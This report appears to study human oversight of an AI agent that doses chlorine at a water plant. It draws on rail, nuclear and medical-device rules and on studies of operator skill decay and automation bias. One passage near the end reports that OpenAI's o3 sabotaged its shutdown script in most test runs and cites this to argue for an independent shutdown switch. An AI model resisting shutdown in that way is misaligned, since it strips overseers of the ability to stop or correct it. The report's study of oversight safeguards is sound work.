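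This is the most useful model for AI-assisted operation in any of the three fields. The railroad must define the engineer's role before deciding what to practice, and the requirement to start and stop by hand ensures that some of the practice covers difficult driving. Its weakness is that the railroad proposes the frequency of practice in its safety plan, so the wording alone would allow four hours every month or four hours every three years.

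### Medical devices and the clinician's own license

States license nurses, and hospitals decide who may use which equipment. No federal agency licenses nurses to use a particular infusion pump. The FDA's preference for a safer design over more training makes sense here, because a nurse who changes jobs may have to use an unfamiliar pump on the first day.

Mammography is an exception, because Congress passed a law on its quality in 1992. Under the FDA's regulations, radiologists who interpret mammograms must have read at least 960 examinations in the previous 24 months, an average of 40 a month. Examinations read with software count the same as those read without it. A radiologist in an arrangement like the Swedish trial's could therefore keep meeting the quota without reading any mammograms unaided.

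| | Reactor operator (Part 55) | Operator with a general license (Part 53) | Locomotive engineer (Part 240) | Device user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the person qualified | The NRC | The employer, under a program the NRC approves | The railroad, under a program the FRA can reject | A state board and the hospital |
| Later testing | Operating test every year, written examination every two years | At intervals the company proposes | Observation and an unannounced test every year | No federal test for most devices |
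| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Whatever the proficiency program specifies | No general minimum of hours; manual driving if the train drives itself | None for most devices; 960 examinations in two years for mammography |

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional's skill comes from four endoscopy centers in Poland. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. At the end of 2021, the centers began using software that highlights possible polyps. After that, the examination date determined whether the doctor had the software's help.

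The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They used the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Colonoscopies | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
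| Afterward, without the software | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, with the software | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). It was still lower after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the result. The doctors did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The second period also overlapped with the Omicron wave of Covid-19, which may have affected who came in. A comparison with similar centers that had no AI would have helped separate these explanations.

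The bottom row of the table is also hard to explain. Randomized trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection, yet doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. Fatigue, a change in patients, or a loss of skill that the software only partly offset would each lower both of the later rates, and the figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

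Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may have kept it but searched less carefully because they were used to prompts from the AI. That would be no better for patients, but it would need a different remedy, since extra practice does little for someone who already knows how to look. The study gives hospitals good reason to monitor unaided performance after introducing AI, but it is too weak to predict how much skill a water plant's operators would lose.

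### Which skills fade

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. A review of 53 articles on skill decay by Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) also found that, without practice, skill at mental tasks declined more than skill at physical ones.

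Sixteen pilots are a small sample, and flying differs from water treatment. But the pattern suggests that operators' ability to predict how the chlorine residual will change is a greater concern at the water plant than whether they remember how to turn a valve.

New operators may never acquire the skill, as Bainbridge warned. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practiced with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students who had no chatbot, but 17 percent worse on an examination where neither group had one. A second version, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, largely avoided the harm. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a more capable system would presumably give students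 even less reason to work out the answers themselves.

### A manual-practice requirement for the water plant

American states already certify drinking water operators, under federal guidelines that call for an examination and for renewal at least every three years. The plant's owners therefore only have to add what the agent makes necessary. They could write it like this:

1. **Before using the agent.** A new operator sets chlorine doses by hand for at least 40 hours under supervision, and passes a simulator test without the agent.
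2. **Every quarter.** Each operator controls the dose for four hours in a row while the screen hides the agent's proposals. Before each change, the operator writes down the residual they expect. During the session, they also switch to the standby chlorine pump and back. The independent cutoff stays on throughout.
3. **Every year.** Each operator works through three exercises on the simulator without the agent: a storm, a fouled sensor and a restart of treatment. The storm is the same one every year.
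4. **After a missed quarter.** The operator does not work a shift alone until they have completed a session under supervision.
5. **Review.** The plant compares each operator's results with that operator's earlier ones. If several people are getting worse, the plant increases the practice.

The length of the quarterly session depends on how long water takes to pass through the contact tank. If that takes an hour, an operator who changes the dose waits an hour to see the full effect. Four hours therefore allow about three attempts, with time to learn from each, while a one-hour session would end just as the first result came in. The written prediction gives operators practice in the judgment that Casner's pilots had trouble with, and gives the instructor something to discuss afterward.

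With eight operators, the sessions total 128 hours a year, or about 1.5 percent of the time the plant runs. Doses may be slightly less accurate during those hours, but the cutoff protects against a serious mistake. The plant can postpone a session if the river is in an unusual state, so operators should practice the storm on the simulator.

Repeating the same storm each year avoids one of the difficulties in the Polish study, because a lower score cannot be due to river water that was harder to treat. A steady score could still hide some loss of skill, since operators may remember part of the storm from the year before. The plant should take the first measurement before it switches the agent on, preferably during the shadow run, when operators are still setting every dose themselves.

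Nobody has shown that four hours a quarter is enough to keep this skill, so the review matters more than the number.

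## Keep the operator attentive and prevent over-reliance

Practice keeps operators able to judge a dose, but they also have to look at it. One reason they may not look is over-reliance, which means trusting automation beyond what it can do. The FRA has recently found signs of over-reliance among train crews who work with PTC.

### Seven collisions at restricted speed

Railroads use restricted speed where something may be on the track ahead, for example when one train follows another into a siding. The crew must drive slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see, and never faster than 20 mph. Two trains approaching each other under this rule can therefore both stop before they collide.

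PTC can enforce only the 20 mph limit in the restricted-speed rule. In Restricted Mode, it typically stops a train from exceeding that limit, but it doesn't detect a standing train or a misaligned switch. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (September 2026), some crews have been relying on the enforced limit to comply with the whole rule.

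The advisory lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026, at 12, 13, 13, 17, 20, 27 and 30 mph. One injured passengers and crew, and another involved three trains. The FRA names excessive reliance on PTC, distraction and failure to slow down in poor visibility among the frequent factors in such collisions. These findings are preliminary. The advisory doesn't match factors to individual collisions or report whether PTC was working in each case, so readers can't tell how many of the seven were due to over-reliance.

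Five of the seven trains were going no faster than the limit when they hit something. The reason a limit isn't enough is that a train's stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the time before the brakes take effect and *a* is the rate at which they slow the train. Assume a delay of 3 seconds and braking of 0.15 m/s², which are illustrative figures for a heavy freight train. At 20 mph, or 8.94 meters per second, the train covers 27 meters before it starts to slow and another 266 while braking, or 293 in all.

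| Speed | Distance to stop | Clear view needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 293 m | about 590 m |
| 15 mph | 170 m | 340 m |
| 10 mph | 80 m | 160 m |
| 5 mph | 23 m | about 50 m |

Suppose a curve limits the crew's view to 160 meters. They should be going 10 mph, but PTC allows 20. If they are going 20 when a standing train appears at the edge of their view, and they brake as quickly as the formula assumes, they will still hit it at about 14 mph. Some of the speeds in the advisory are close to that, though this doesn't prove that those collisions happened the same way.

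The FRA recommends that railroads review the collisions with their crews, improve training, stress that PTC doesn't replace the crew's judgment, test more trains at restricted speed and eliminate distractions in the cab. None of this would change what the crew sees on the screen. The FDA's preference for better design over more training makes sense here too. PTC already calculates braking distances so that it can stop a train before a signal. Showing the current stopping distance beside the speed limit would let the engineer compare it with the view ahead. The FRA's *Safety Bulletin 2026-01; Movement at Restricted Speed* (2026) reminded railroads of the same rule in January, and two of the seven collisions happened afterward, one later that month and one in May.

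The water plant's independent cutoff could mislead its operator in the same way. An operator who relies on it may come to assume that any dose is good if it doesn't trip the cutoff, even if the residual has been falling for three days.

### Thirty minutes "in-the-loop"

To prevent over-reliance, the FRA's design criteria for train control, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 236*, require an interface to give operators active functions to perform, feedback on the results of their actions, and information about what the automation is doing and how well it is working. Designers must also consider ways to keep the operator active, including having the system give reasons for its automated actions, warn operators before they have to act, and even out their workload.

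Under one item on this list, the system must require the operator to remain "in-the-loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time. This is hard to apply because Appendix E doesn't define the phrase or explain what may happen after the 30 minutes. It could mean driving the train by hand, which would give the engineer time to get a feel for the controls. It could also mean only watching the automation, but half an hour is about as long as attention lasted in the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. A supplier could build a system around either reading and argue that it complied.

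A requirement for the water plant should specify what the operator must do and how often. For example, once an hour the operator could enter the chlorine residual they expect an hour later, and the screen would then show the prediction beside the measured value. Making the prediction takes less than a minute and is difficult without checking the dose, the flow and the recent trend. The comparisons also give the plant a record of whether each operator understands the process accurately.

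### Alerters

An alerter sounds an alarm when a locomotive engineer has not touched the controls for a while, and stops the train if the engineer still does not respond. Freight locomotives that lead trains at more than 25 mph must have one. In FindLaw's text of the rule, listed as current in January 2025, the number of seconds before the alarm is 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, or 40 seconds at 60 mph and 120 seconds at 20 mph. On passenger trains, railroads set the interval themselves and must document their reasons, and some older locomotives can use a deadman control, which the engineer has to keep holding or pressing.

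The alerter's interval shrinks as speed rises, so a freight train travels the same distance before the alarm, about 1,070 meters, at any speed of 20 mph or more. At 20 mph, that is more than three times the illustrative stopping distance. An engineer could stop paying attention, travel the full sight distance the rule requires, and hit another train before the alerter sounded.

The alerter also resets when the engineer moves the throttle, sounds the horn or rings the bell, so it can detect that someone has fallen asleep or collapsed, but not that an alert person is looking in the wrong place. An "Are you there?" button at the water plant would have the same limitation. It would be worth installing for a lone operator on the night shift, as long as nobody cites it in the safety case as evidence that someone is checking the dose.

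### A second person

Another remedy is to have two people in the cab. American trains usually carry an engineer, who controls the train's movement, and a conductor, who leads the crew and deals with dispatchers and unusual problems. In April 2024 the FRA made two crew members the default. Smaller railroads can use one person after notifying the agency and adopting rules on alerters, radio contact and accident response. Under these terms, only their established one-person operations can carry hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

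Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it over a dissent on August 11, 2026, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The railroads' best argument was that the FRA still had no accident data establishing that one-person crews were less safe. The FRA had dropped an earlier proposal in 2019 for that reason. To support the new rule, it relied on research into the mental demands of the job, a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human factors from 2013 to 2022, and first-hand accounts. One former engineer described a conductor who ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn a child on the track after the horn and bell had failed.

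The court held that an agency may act on this kind of evidence because major accidents are rare, and waiting for enough of them would defeat the purpose of the rule. The ruling settles whether the FRA may require a second person, but it does not establish how much safer two people are than one.

A second person may not cure over-reliance. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review of research on automation for nuclear regulators, cites an experiment in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume that the other has checked. The FRA's advisory also mentions distraction among both engineers and conductors. The strongest argument for having a conductor is that the conductor can do work that the engineer and PTC can't, such as setting hand brakes or clearing a blocked crossing for an ambulance.

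A second operator at the water plant would be similarly useful for running the pumps by hand while the first calls the engineer. But the second operator can check the dose independently only by testing a water sample before seeing the screen.

### Limits on working hours

Tired people notice less, and both railroads and reactors have binding limits on working hours. The figures for freight crews come from the United States Code's *Nonapplication, exemption, and alternate hours of service regime* and the section that follows it, which Congress last amended in 2008. The figures for reactor staff come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Work hours*, as of July 16, 2026.

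| | Freight train crews | Reactor operators and other covered staff |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time on duty | 12 hours in a row | 16 hours in any 24, and 26 in any 48 |
| Rest before the next shift | 10 hours | 10 hours, or 8 if the crew is changing schedules |
| Longer break | Usually 48 hours after six days in a row | 34 hours in any nine days |
| Total hours | 276 a month, including some waiting and travel | 72 in any seven days, plus either a 54-hour weekly average or a minimum number of days off |

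Railroads have a stricter limit on hours in a single shift, but their monthly limit of 276 hours, about 64 a week, is looser than the limit for reactors. Passenger train crews have separate limits. Reactor companies can waive the reactor limits under certain conditions.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed more exceptions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company could use alternative controls on fatigue for up to 60 days if outside conditions forced its staff to stay on site. Under the separate proposal for microreactors, companies could design their own fitness-for-duty programs for some plants that stay safe without their operators. These programs cover fatigue as well as drugs and alcohol. Companies should check whether the NRC has adopted either change before they rely on it.

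During an employee's ten hours of rest, the railroad law forbids a railroad to phone or page them in a way that is likely to disturb that rest, except in an emergency. A similar rule would suit a small water plant well, because an on-call engineer who gets three routine calls a night will be exhausted when treatment stops. But limits on hours alone cannot keep even a rested operator attentive through a quiet shift.

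### What wrong advice does to doctors

Medicine has the most controlled experiments on people who receive wrong advice from a machine. Researchers call over-reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Stein summarizes a randomized study in which clinicians from 13 states diagnosed patients from written cases. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when the model also explained itself. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations hardly helped, since accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline with them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

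If sound advice adds 2.9 points and bad advice subtracts 11.3, a rough estimate is that an aid helps on average only when more than about 80 percent of its advice is sound. The water plant's agent gives sound advice far more often than that, so it probably improves the average dose. But a better average is not enough if the remaining errors include the one that could make people ill.

Training in AI does not remove the effect. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). A randomly chosen half got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. They scored about 73 percent on average, while those with error-free suggestions scored 85 percent. Because no group worked without ChatGPT, the trial cannot separate the harm of bad advice from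 the loss of good advice.

### What reduces the effect

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each got six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, along with an estimated accuracy for each recommendation and a red, yellow or green light. For these estimates, the researchers averaged the ratings of three language models from different families.

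The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the interval is wide, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the light. The light is also automation, so people can over-rely on it too. At the water plant, a light based on the same fouled sensor as the proposal could show green for a dangerous dose, so it should use an instrument that the agent does not.

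The trial was also easier than real work in one respect, because half of the recommendations were wrong. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. An operator who sees one bad proposal in 1,000 has a much harder task than the physicians had.

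Stein's review describes two other remedies. One is to make the automation fail deliberately during training. Pilots who experience such failures rely on the automation less blindly than pilots who are only told it can fail, although some bias remains. The other is to make operators personally accountable for the result. People who feel accountable make fewer errors of both kinds, while merely following a procedure does not give the same protection. But operators who are accountable for a result they don't really control become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

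A more direct method is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a judge who enters reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score, and must then reconcile the two if they differ. The water plant's operator could likewise enter a dose before seeing the agent's proposal. This keeps the agent's number from becoming the operator's starting point, but it takes time, so it suits large, infrequent changes.

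### Too little trust

An operator can also fail by rejecting good advice. If a storm is coming and the operator keeps the old dose because the agent was wrong last week, the city gets poorly disinfected water. Frequent false alarms encourage such under-trust.

Medicine has examples of good advice that went unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases either with GPT-4 and their usual references or with the references alone. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only the references. The physicians may have distrusted GPT-4's answers, but they may also have asked it poor questions, while the researchers had written the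 prompt that GPT-4 used by itself. Models have improved greatly since then, so ignoring a correct answer probably does more harm now.

The aim is calibrated trust, in which people check advice more closely when it is more likely to be wrong. Measures against over-reliance can easily go too far and lead operators to reject sound advice. Suppose the water plant warns its operators about the agent so strongly that they catch every bad proposal but also reject 2 percent of the sound ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, they would reject about 20 sound proposals for each bad one they caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does. Keeping the present dose for ten more minutes while someone tests a sample is usually harmless, but it may not be during a storm. The plant should therefore report the number of bad proposals accepted together with the number of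 sound ones rejected, since a supervisor who sees only the first number will keep pushing operators toward rejecting everything.

### Four hundred approvals in a shift

After reading about the seven collisions, the water plant's owners might stop letting the agent make small changes on its own and have the operator approve every one. Suppose the agent proposes 400 changes in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. Properly checking the flow, the dose and the residual takes about a minute, so the operator would spend about 400 of the shift's 480 minutes checking proposals. That leaves about 80 minutes for eating, testing samples, answering alarms and inspecting the pumps.

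Nobody would work like this for long. An operator who spent ten seconds on each proposal would finish in 67 minutes, and the results would be just as good on nearly every night. The plant's records would show 400 human approvals per shift, even though the operator had used almost no judgment. Htin objects for this reason to laws that require a person to be present without making sure that the person can do the job.

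The owners would do better to keep the earlier arrangement, in which the agent can change the dose by up to 0.5 milligrams per liter on its own. They should also limit the total change in any hour, because four small increases add up to a large one. If this leaves the operator five proposals a shift, spending ten minutes on each would take less than an hour. Ten minutes is enough time to enter a dose first, look at the trends and test a sample if something seems odd.

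Even at five proposals a shift, if one in 1,000 were bad, operators would see a bad one only about once in 200 shifts. The plant could give them more practice at catching errors by adding test proposals. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, occasionally inserting the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. At the water plant, the software would occasionally show a proposal that the real readings contradict, such as a large dose increase while the residual is steady. It would reveal the test as soon as the operator decided, and a block outside the agent's control would keep the test dose from reaching the pump. The software would not run tests while an alarm was active.

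With one planted proposal every two shifts, about one in 11 proposals would be bad. The plant runs 1,095 shifts a year, so it would collect nearly 550 test results from its eight operators. The results would not be independent, and operators who know about the tests may be more careful, which is one aim of the tests. The owners would still learn much more about how often their operators miss a bad dose than they would from a single day on a simulator. Managers should use the results to improve the screen and the training, and should not discipline anyone for a miss, because that would teach operators to reject whatever looks like a test.

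## Design safe failure and the handover of control

Even an operator who catches every planted test proposal needs to know what the water plant will do if the agent's computer crashes during a storm. The owners have to decide in advance what the plant will do and how control will pass to the operator.

### How long a safe state lasts

The US railroad regulation *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems* defines a safe state as one in which a failed system can't kill or injure anyone, make workers ill, or damage or destroy equipment, among other harms. The three fields differ greatly in how easily a machine can reach such a state and how long it can stay there.

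| Machine | What stopping it does | How long that stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Ends the danger from its own motion | Days, if signals keep other trains away |
| Reactor | Ends the chain reaction but not the heat | As long as cooling continues |
| Insulin pump | Cuts off a drug the patient needs | A few hours at most for many patients with type 1 diabetes |
| Ventilator | Ends breathing for a patient who can't breathe unaided | Not at all: brain damage can begin within minutes |

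A reactor stays hot because radioactive products in the fuel keep decaying. A standard approximation for this heat, as a share of full power, is

*P*/*P*₀ ≈ 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

where *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. A reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year would still produce about 32 megawatts an hour after shutdown and 14 megawatts after a day. Fourteen megawatts can boil away more than 20 metric tons of water an hour. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when the earthquake struck on March 11, 2011. Less than an hour later a tsunami knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

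Safe failure is generally difficult because stopping a machine doesn't remove what is already in the system. A train still has momentum, and insulin already under a patient's skin keeps working for hours.

Sometimes no available state is harmless. The eCFR's *Reliability and Safety Criteria, All Automated Vital Systems* (text of July 30, 2026), which covers automation on ships, allows for this by requiring an evaluation of each system to find the failsafe state with the "least critical consequence". This rule suits a water plant better than one that demands a state without any hazard.

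### Signals that fail toward stop

A fail-safe system is designed so that a fault puts it in its safe state. The classic example is the track circuit, which sends a small current through the rails to hold up a relay. A train's wheels and axles short the circuit, the relay drops, and the signal behind the train shows stop. A broken rail, a dead battery or a cut wire will usually drop the relay too, so the designer doesn't have to predict which of them will happen.

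Part 236 of the Code of Federal Regulations (June 11, 2026 text) requires this "closed circuit principle" for nearly all railroad control circuits that affect safety. Rust or sand on the rails can stop the wheels from shorting the circuit, so the regulation requires a railroad that knows of such conditions to protect its trains in some other way.

Appendix C to Part 236 extends the idea to computers. Before the system permits an action, it must verify that every necessary condition is present, and keep verifying for as long as the permission lasts. No single failure may cause a serious hazard. If a hidden fault could combine with a second fault to cause a serious hazard, the system must detect the second fault and go to a safe state. The system must also operate safely when operators omit actions prescribed by the procedures.

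Designers often meet such requirements with duplicate equipment, which helps most when the duplicates fail independently. Suppose each of three chlorine sensors has a 1 percent chance of missing an overdose, and the plant acts on the majority reading. With independent failures, the chance that at least two miss it is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03 percent. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from something that affects all three, such as dirt, the chance rises to about 0.12 percent. Appendix C therefore forbids designers from assuming independence where a common failure exists.

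Appendix C accepts designs in which separate teams write two or more programs for the same task and the system goes to a safe state if their results disagree. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They ran a million test cases on each of 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

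AI models have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models and reports that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance in a multiple-choice test. Still, a plant that has a second model check the first should not multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong. A chlorine sensor and a relay are a better check because they work without any reasoning about the river.

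### The 2009 Metro collision

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The track circuit under the stopped train had not detected it, so the automatic control system kept sending the train behind commands to proceed. There was no alarm in the cab, and the operator could not see the stopped train early enough to brake in time.

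In its 2010 report, the National Transportation Safety Board traced the failure to a stray signal that electronic equipment in the track circuit had begun to produce. The stray signal reached the circuit's receiver without passing through the rails, and the receiver registered it as the signal for an empty track. A track circuit is fail-safe against faults that remove that signal, but this fault produced a false one.

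The circuit had been failing to detect trains since a crew replaced one of its components five days earlier. Metro had been warned in 2005, when a similar fault near Rosslyn station nearly caused collisions and operators stopped their trains only because they saw the danger themselves. Its engineers then developed a better test for track circuits, but Metro did not adopt it systemwide, and the NTSB included that omission in the probable cause. The control center's computer generated so many alarms for faulty circuits that controllers routinely dismissed them.

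Frequent testing matters because a silent failure lasts until somebody finds it. If a protective device fails silently at a rate of λ per year and the plant tests it every *T* years, it will be out of action for about λ*T*/2 of the time. A device that fails once in ten years will be out of action 5 percent of the time with yearly tests and 0.4 percent with monthly tests. The water plant's technicians should therefore test the independent cutoff every month by giving its sensor one sample with too much chlorine and another with too little. They should also test it after any repair, because the Metro circuit stopped working properly after maintenance.

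An AI agent could fail like the Metro circuit if it kept sending plausible doses based on a fouled sensor. This would be harder to detect than a crash, which stops the agent's messages. A regular "system healthy" message would show only that the program was running.

### When PTC fails on the way

The eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, as of July 8, 2026, allows a train whose PTC fails during a trip to continue at a speed that depends on what protection remains. The table refers to block signals, which show whether the next stretch of track is clear.

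| Protection that remains | Passenger trains | Freight trains carrying materials poisonous to inhale | Other freight trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block signals | 40 mph | 30 mph | 40 mph |
| Block signals | 59 mph | 40 mph | 49 mph |
| Signals in the cab with automatic train control | 79 mph | 79 mph | 79 mph |

Where PTC is the only way crews receive mandatory orders, the train must keep to restricted speed until the railroad has reserved the track ahead for it. A train with defective onboard equipment can go only as far as the next designated place for repair or exchange.

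These limits include a margin. A passenger train that still has block signals must stay below 60 mph, the same limit Part 236 otherwise sets for passenger trains on lines without them. The margin makes sense because the crew has just lost a protection it was used to. Likewise, after a sensor fails, the water plant could give its agent less freedom than the remaining sensors seem to justify.

A train usually may not depart if its PTC fails to start. A temporary exception expired at the end of 2022. In 2023, PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2024), which also knew of eight system-wide outages. In October 2024, the agency proposed letting trains run during such outages at the speeds in the table for 24 hours, and then only at restricted speed. Railroads that wanted to switch PTC off for planned work would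 have to justify the timing and show that the outage was as short as possible.

Two trade associations, AAR and ASLRRA, objected in their *AAR ASLRRA Comment on PTC Systems NPRM* (2025) that if the limits are safe for the first 24 hours, they are safe afterward. That doesn't follow, because ten days at the same hourly risk are ten times as dangerous as one. The associations argued more convincingly that railroads already have good reason to repair PTC quickly, since one large railroad had calculated that the existing limits would lengthen transit times by about 25 percent. Restricted speed would also leave many crews unable to reach the next crew change within their working hours. Labor organizations, by contrast, worried that flexibility might delay repairs.

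None of these changes had reached the rule on PTC failures by July 2026, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) was still ruling on outages one at a time. Two Florida railroads lost their PTC servers on December 5, 2025, and got permission the same day to run without PTC until the end of December 8, subject to speed limits (FRA, *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests to Operate*, 2025). For planned work, the FRA may require seven days' notice and reasonable efforts to choose the time of least risk. In May 2026, the Long Island Rail Road applied to switch off PTC on about four miles of track (FRA, *Long Island Rail Road's Request to Amend Its Positive Train Control System*, 2026).

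A same-day decision worked in Florida, but someone had to make it while the trains were waiting. The water plant's owners should write down the limits for each kind of failure in advance and say when each permission expires.

### Single failures and the shutdown command

The NRC's general design criteria, in Appendix A to Part 50, date from 1971. Criterion 21 requires a protection system that no single failure can disable. If one event breaks several components, the NRC counts that as a single failure. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or into one that the company has shown to be acceptable on another defined basis, if it is disconnected, loses power or faces harsh conditions such as fire or steam. In many reactors, electromagnetic mechanisms hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops the rods and stops the chain reaction.

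Criterion 24 requires the protection and control systems to be separate enough that adequate protection remains if the control system fails. This is the most useful of the three for an AI agent. If the agent and the cutoff read the same chlorine sensor, one fouled sensor can cause a bad dose and disable the protection against it.

Part 53 requires that licensed operators at both classes of plant be able to start a shutdown immediately from their location, according to the eCFR text of July 13, 2026. An unnecessary shutdown costs money but rarely hurts anyone, so the operator can act on a suspicion. If the operators work far from the reactor, the shutdown command travels over a link that could fail, and the company has to design for that failure.

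The rule does not require the command to bypass the plant's other software, so a buyer of an AI agent should add that requirement. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 test runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. The model is long out of date and the test was artificial, but a separate switch is still worth requiring because it costs very little.

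A company now needs an exemption to depart from a design criterion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal published on July 16, 2026, would remove that requirement. It would also rewrite Criterion 28, which requires companies to analyze accidents in which a control rod drops or shoots out of the core. Companies could propose a different accident to analyze instead.

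There is a good case for some of this, because the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote the criteria for water-cooled reactors, and a rod accident may not be the worst accident in a newer design. But the permission covers the criteria in general, so it would presumably include those on single failures and safe states. Whether that weakens protection depends on how much justification the NRC would require for a departure. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed December 29, 2026 as the date for the final rule.

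### Insulin pumps that lose their controller

Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor and a pump to a controller that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can make a patient unconscious. Too little for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Stopping and continuing can therefore both do harm, so the designer faces the same problem as the water plant's owners.

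The FDA deals with this through special controls, which are binding conditions for a particular type of Class II device. Section 880.5730 of the medical device rules contains the controls for pumps that take commands from a separate controller, which date from the agency's 2019 decision on the first such pump. The maker must ensure safe treatment when the pump loses contact with the controller and when contact returns. The FDA gives the example of a pump that reverts to a preprogrammed, safe rate. The maker must also test whether the pump correctly handles and logs critical events, such as a blocked tube, while contact is lost.

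If Insulet's Omnipod 5 receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it delivers insulin at the lower of its automated rate and the rate programmed for manual use. Low blood sugar can become dangerous faster than a mild shortage of insulin, so the lower rate gives the patient more time. Medtronic's older MiniMed 670G used a fixed fallback rate for up to 90 minutes and then returned the patient to manual settings.

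People may stop using automation if its fallback operates too often. In *One-Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019), Rayhan Lal and colleagues reported that about a third of patients had stopped using the 670G's automation within a year, most often because of trouble with the sensor. An operator might likewise switch off an AI agent that hands back control three times a night.

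### Handing over control

A safety case can rely on a handover only if the operator has enough time. The steps are to notice the warning, understand the situation, act, and wait for the action to take effect:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) + *t*(effect) < *t*(harm)

Similarly, when a company counts manual actions as a backup to digital protection systems, the NRC's reviewers expect the time available for those actions to exceed the time required, with a margin.

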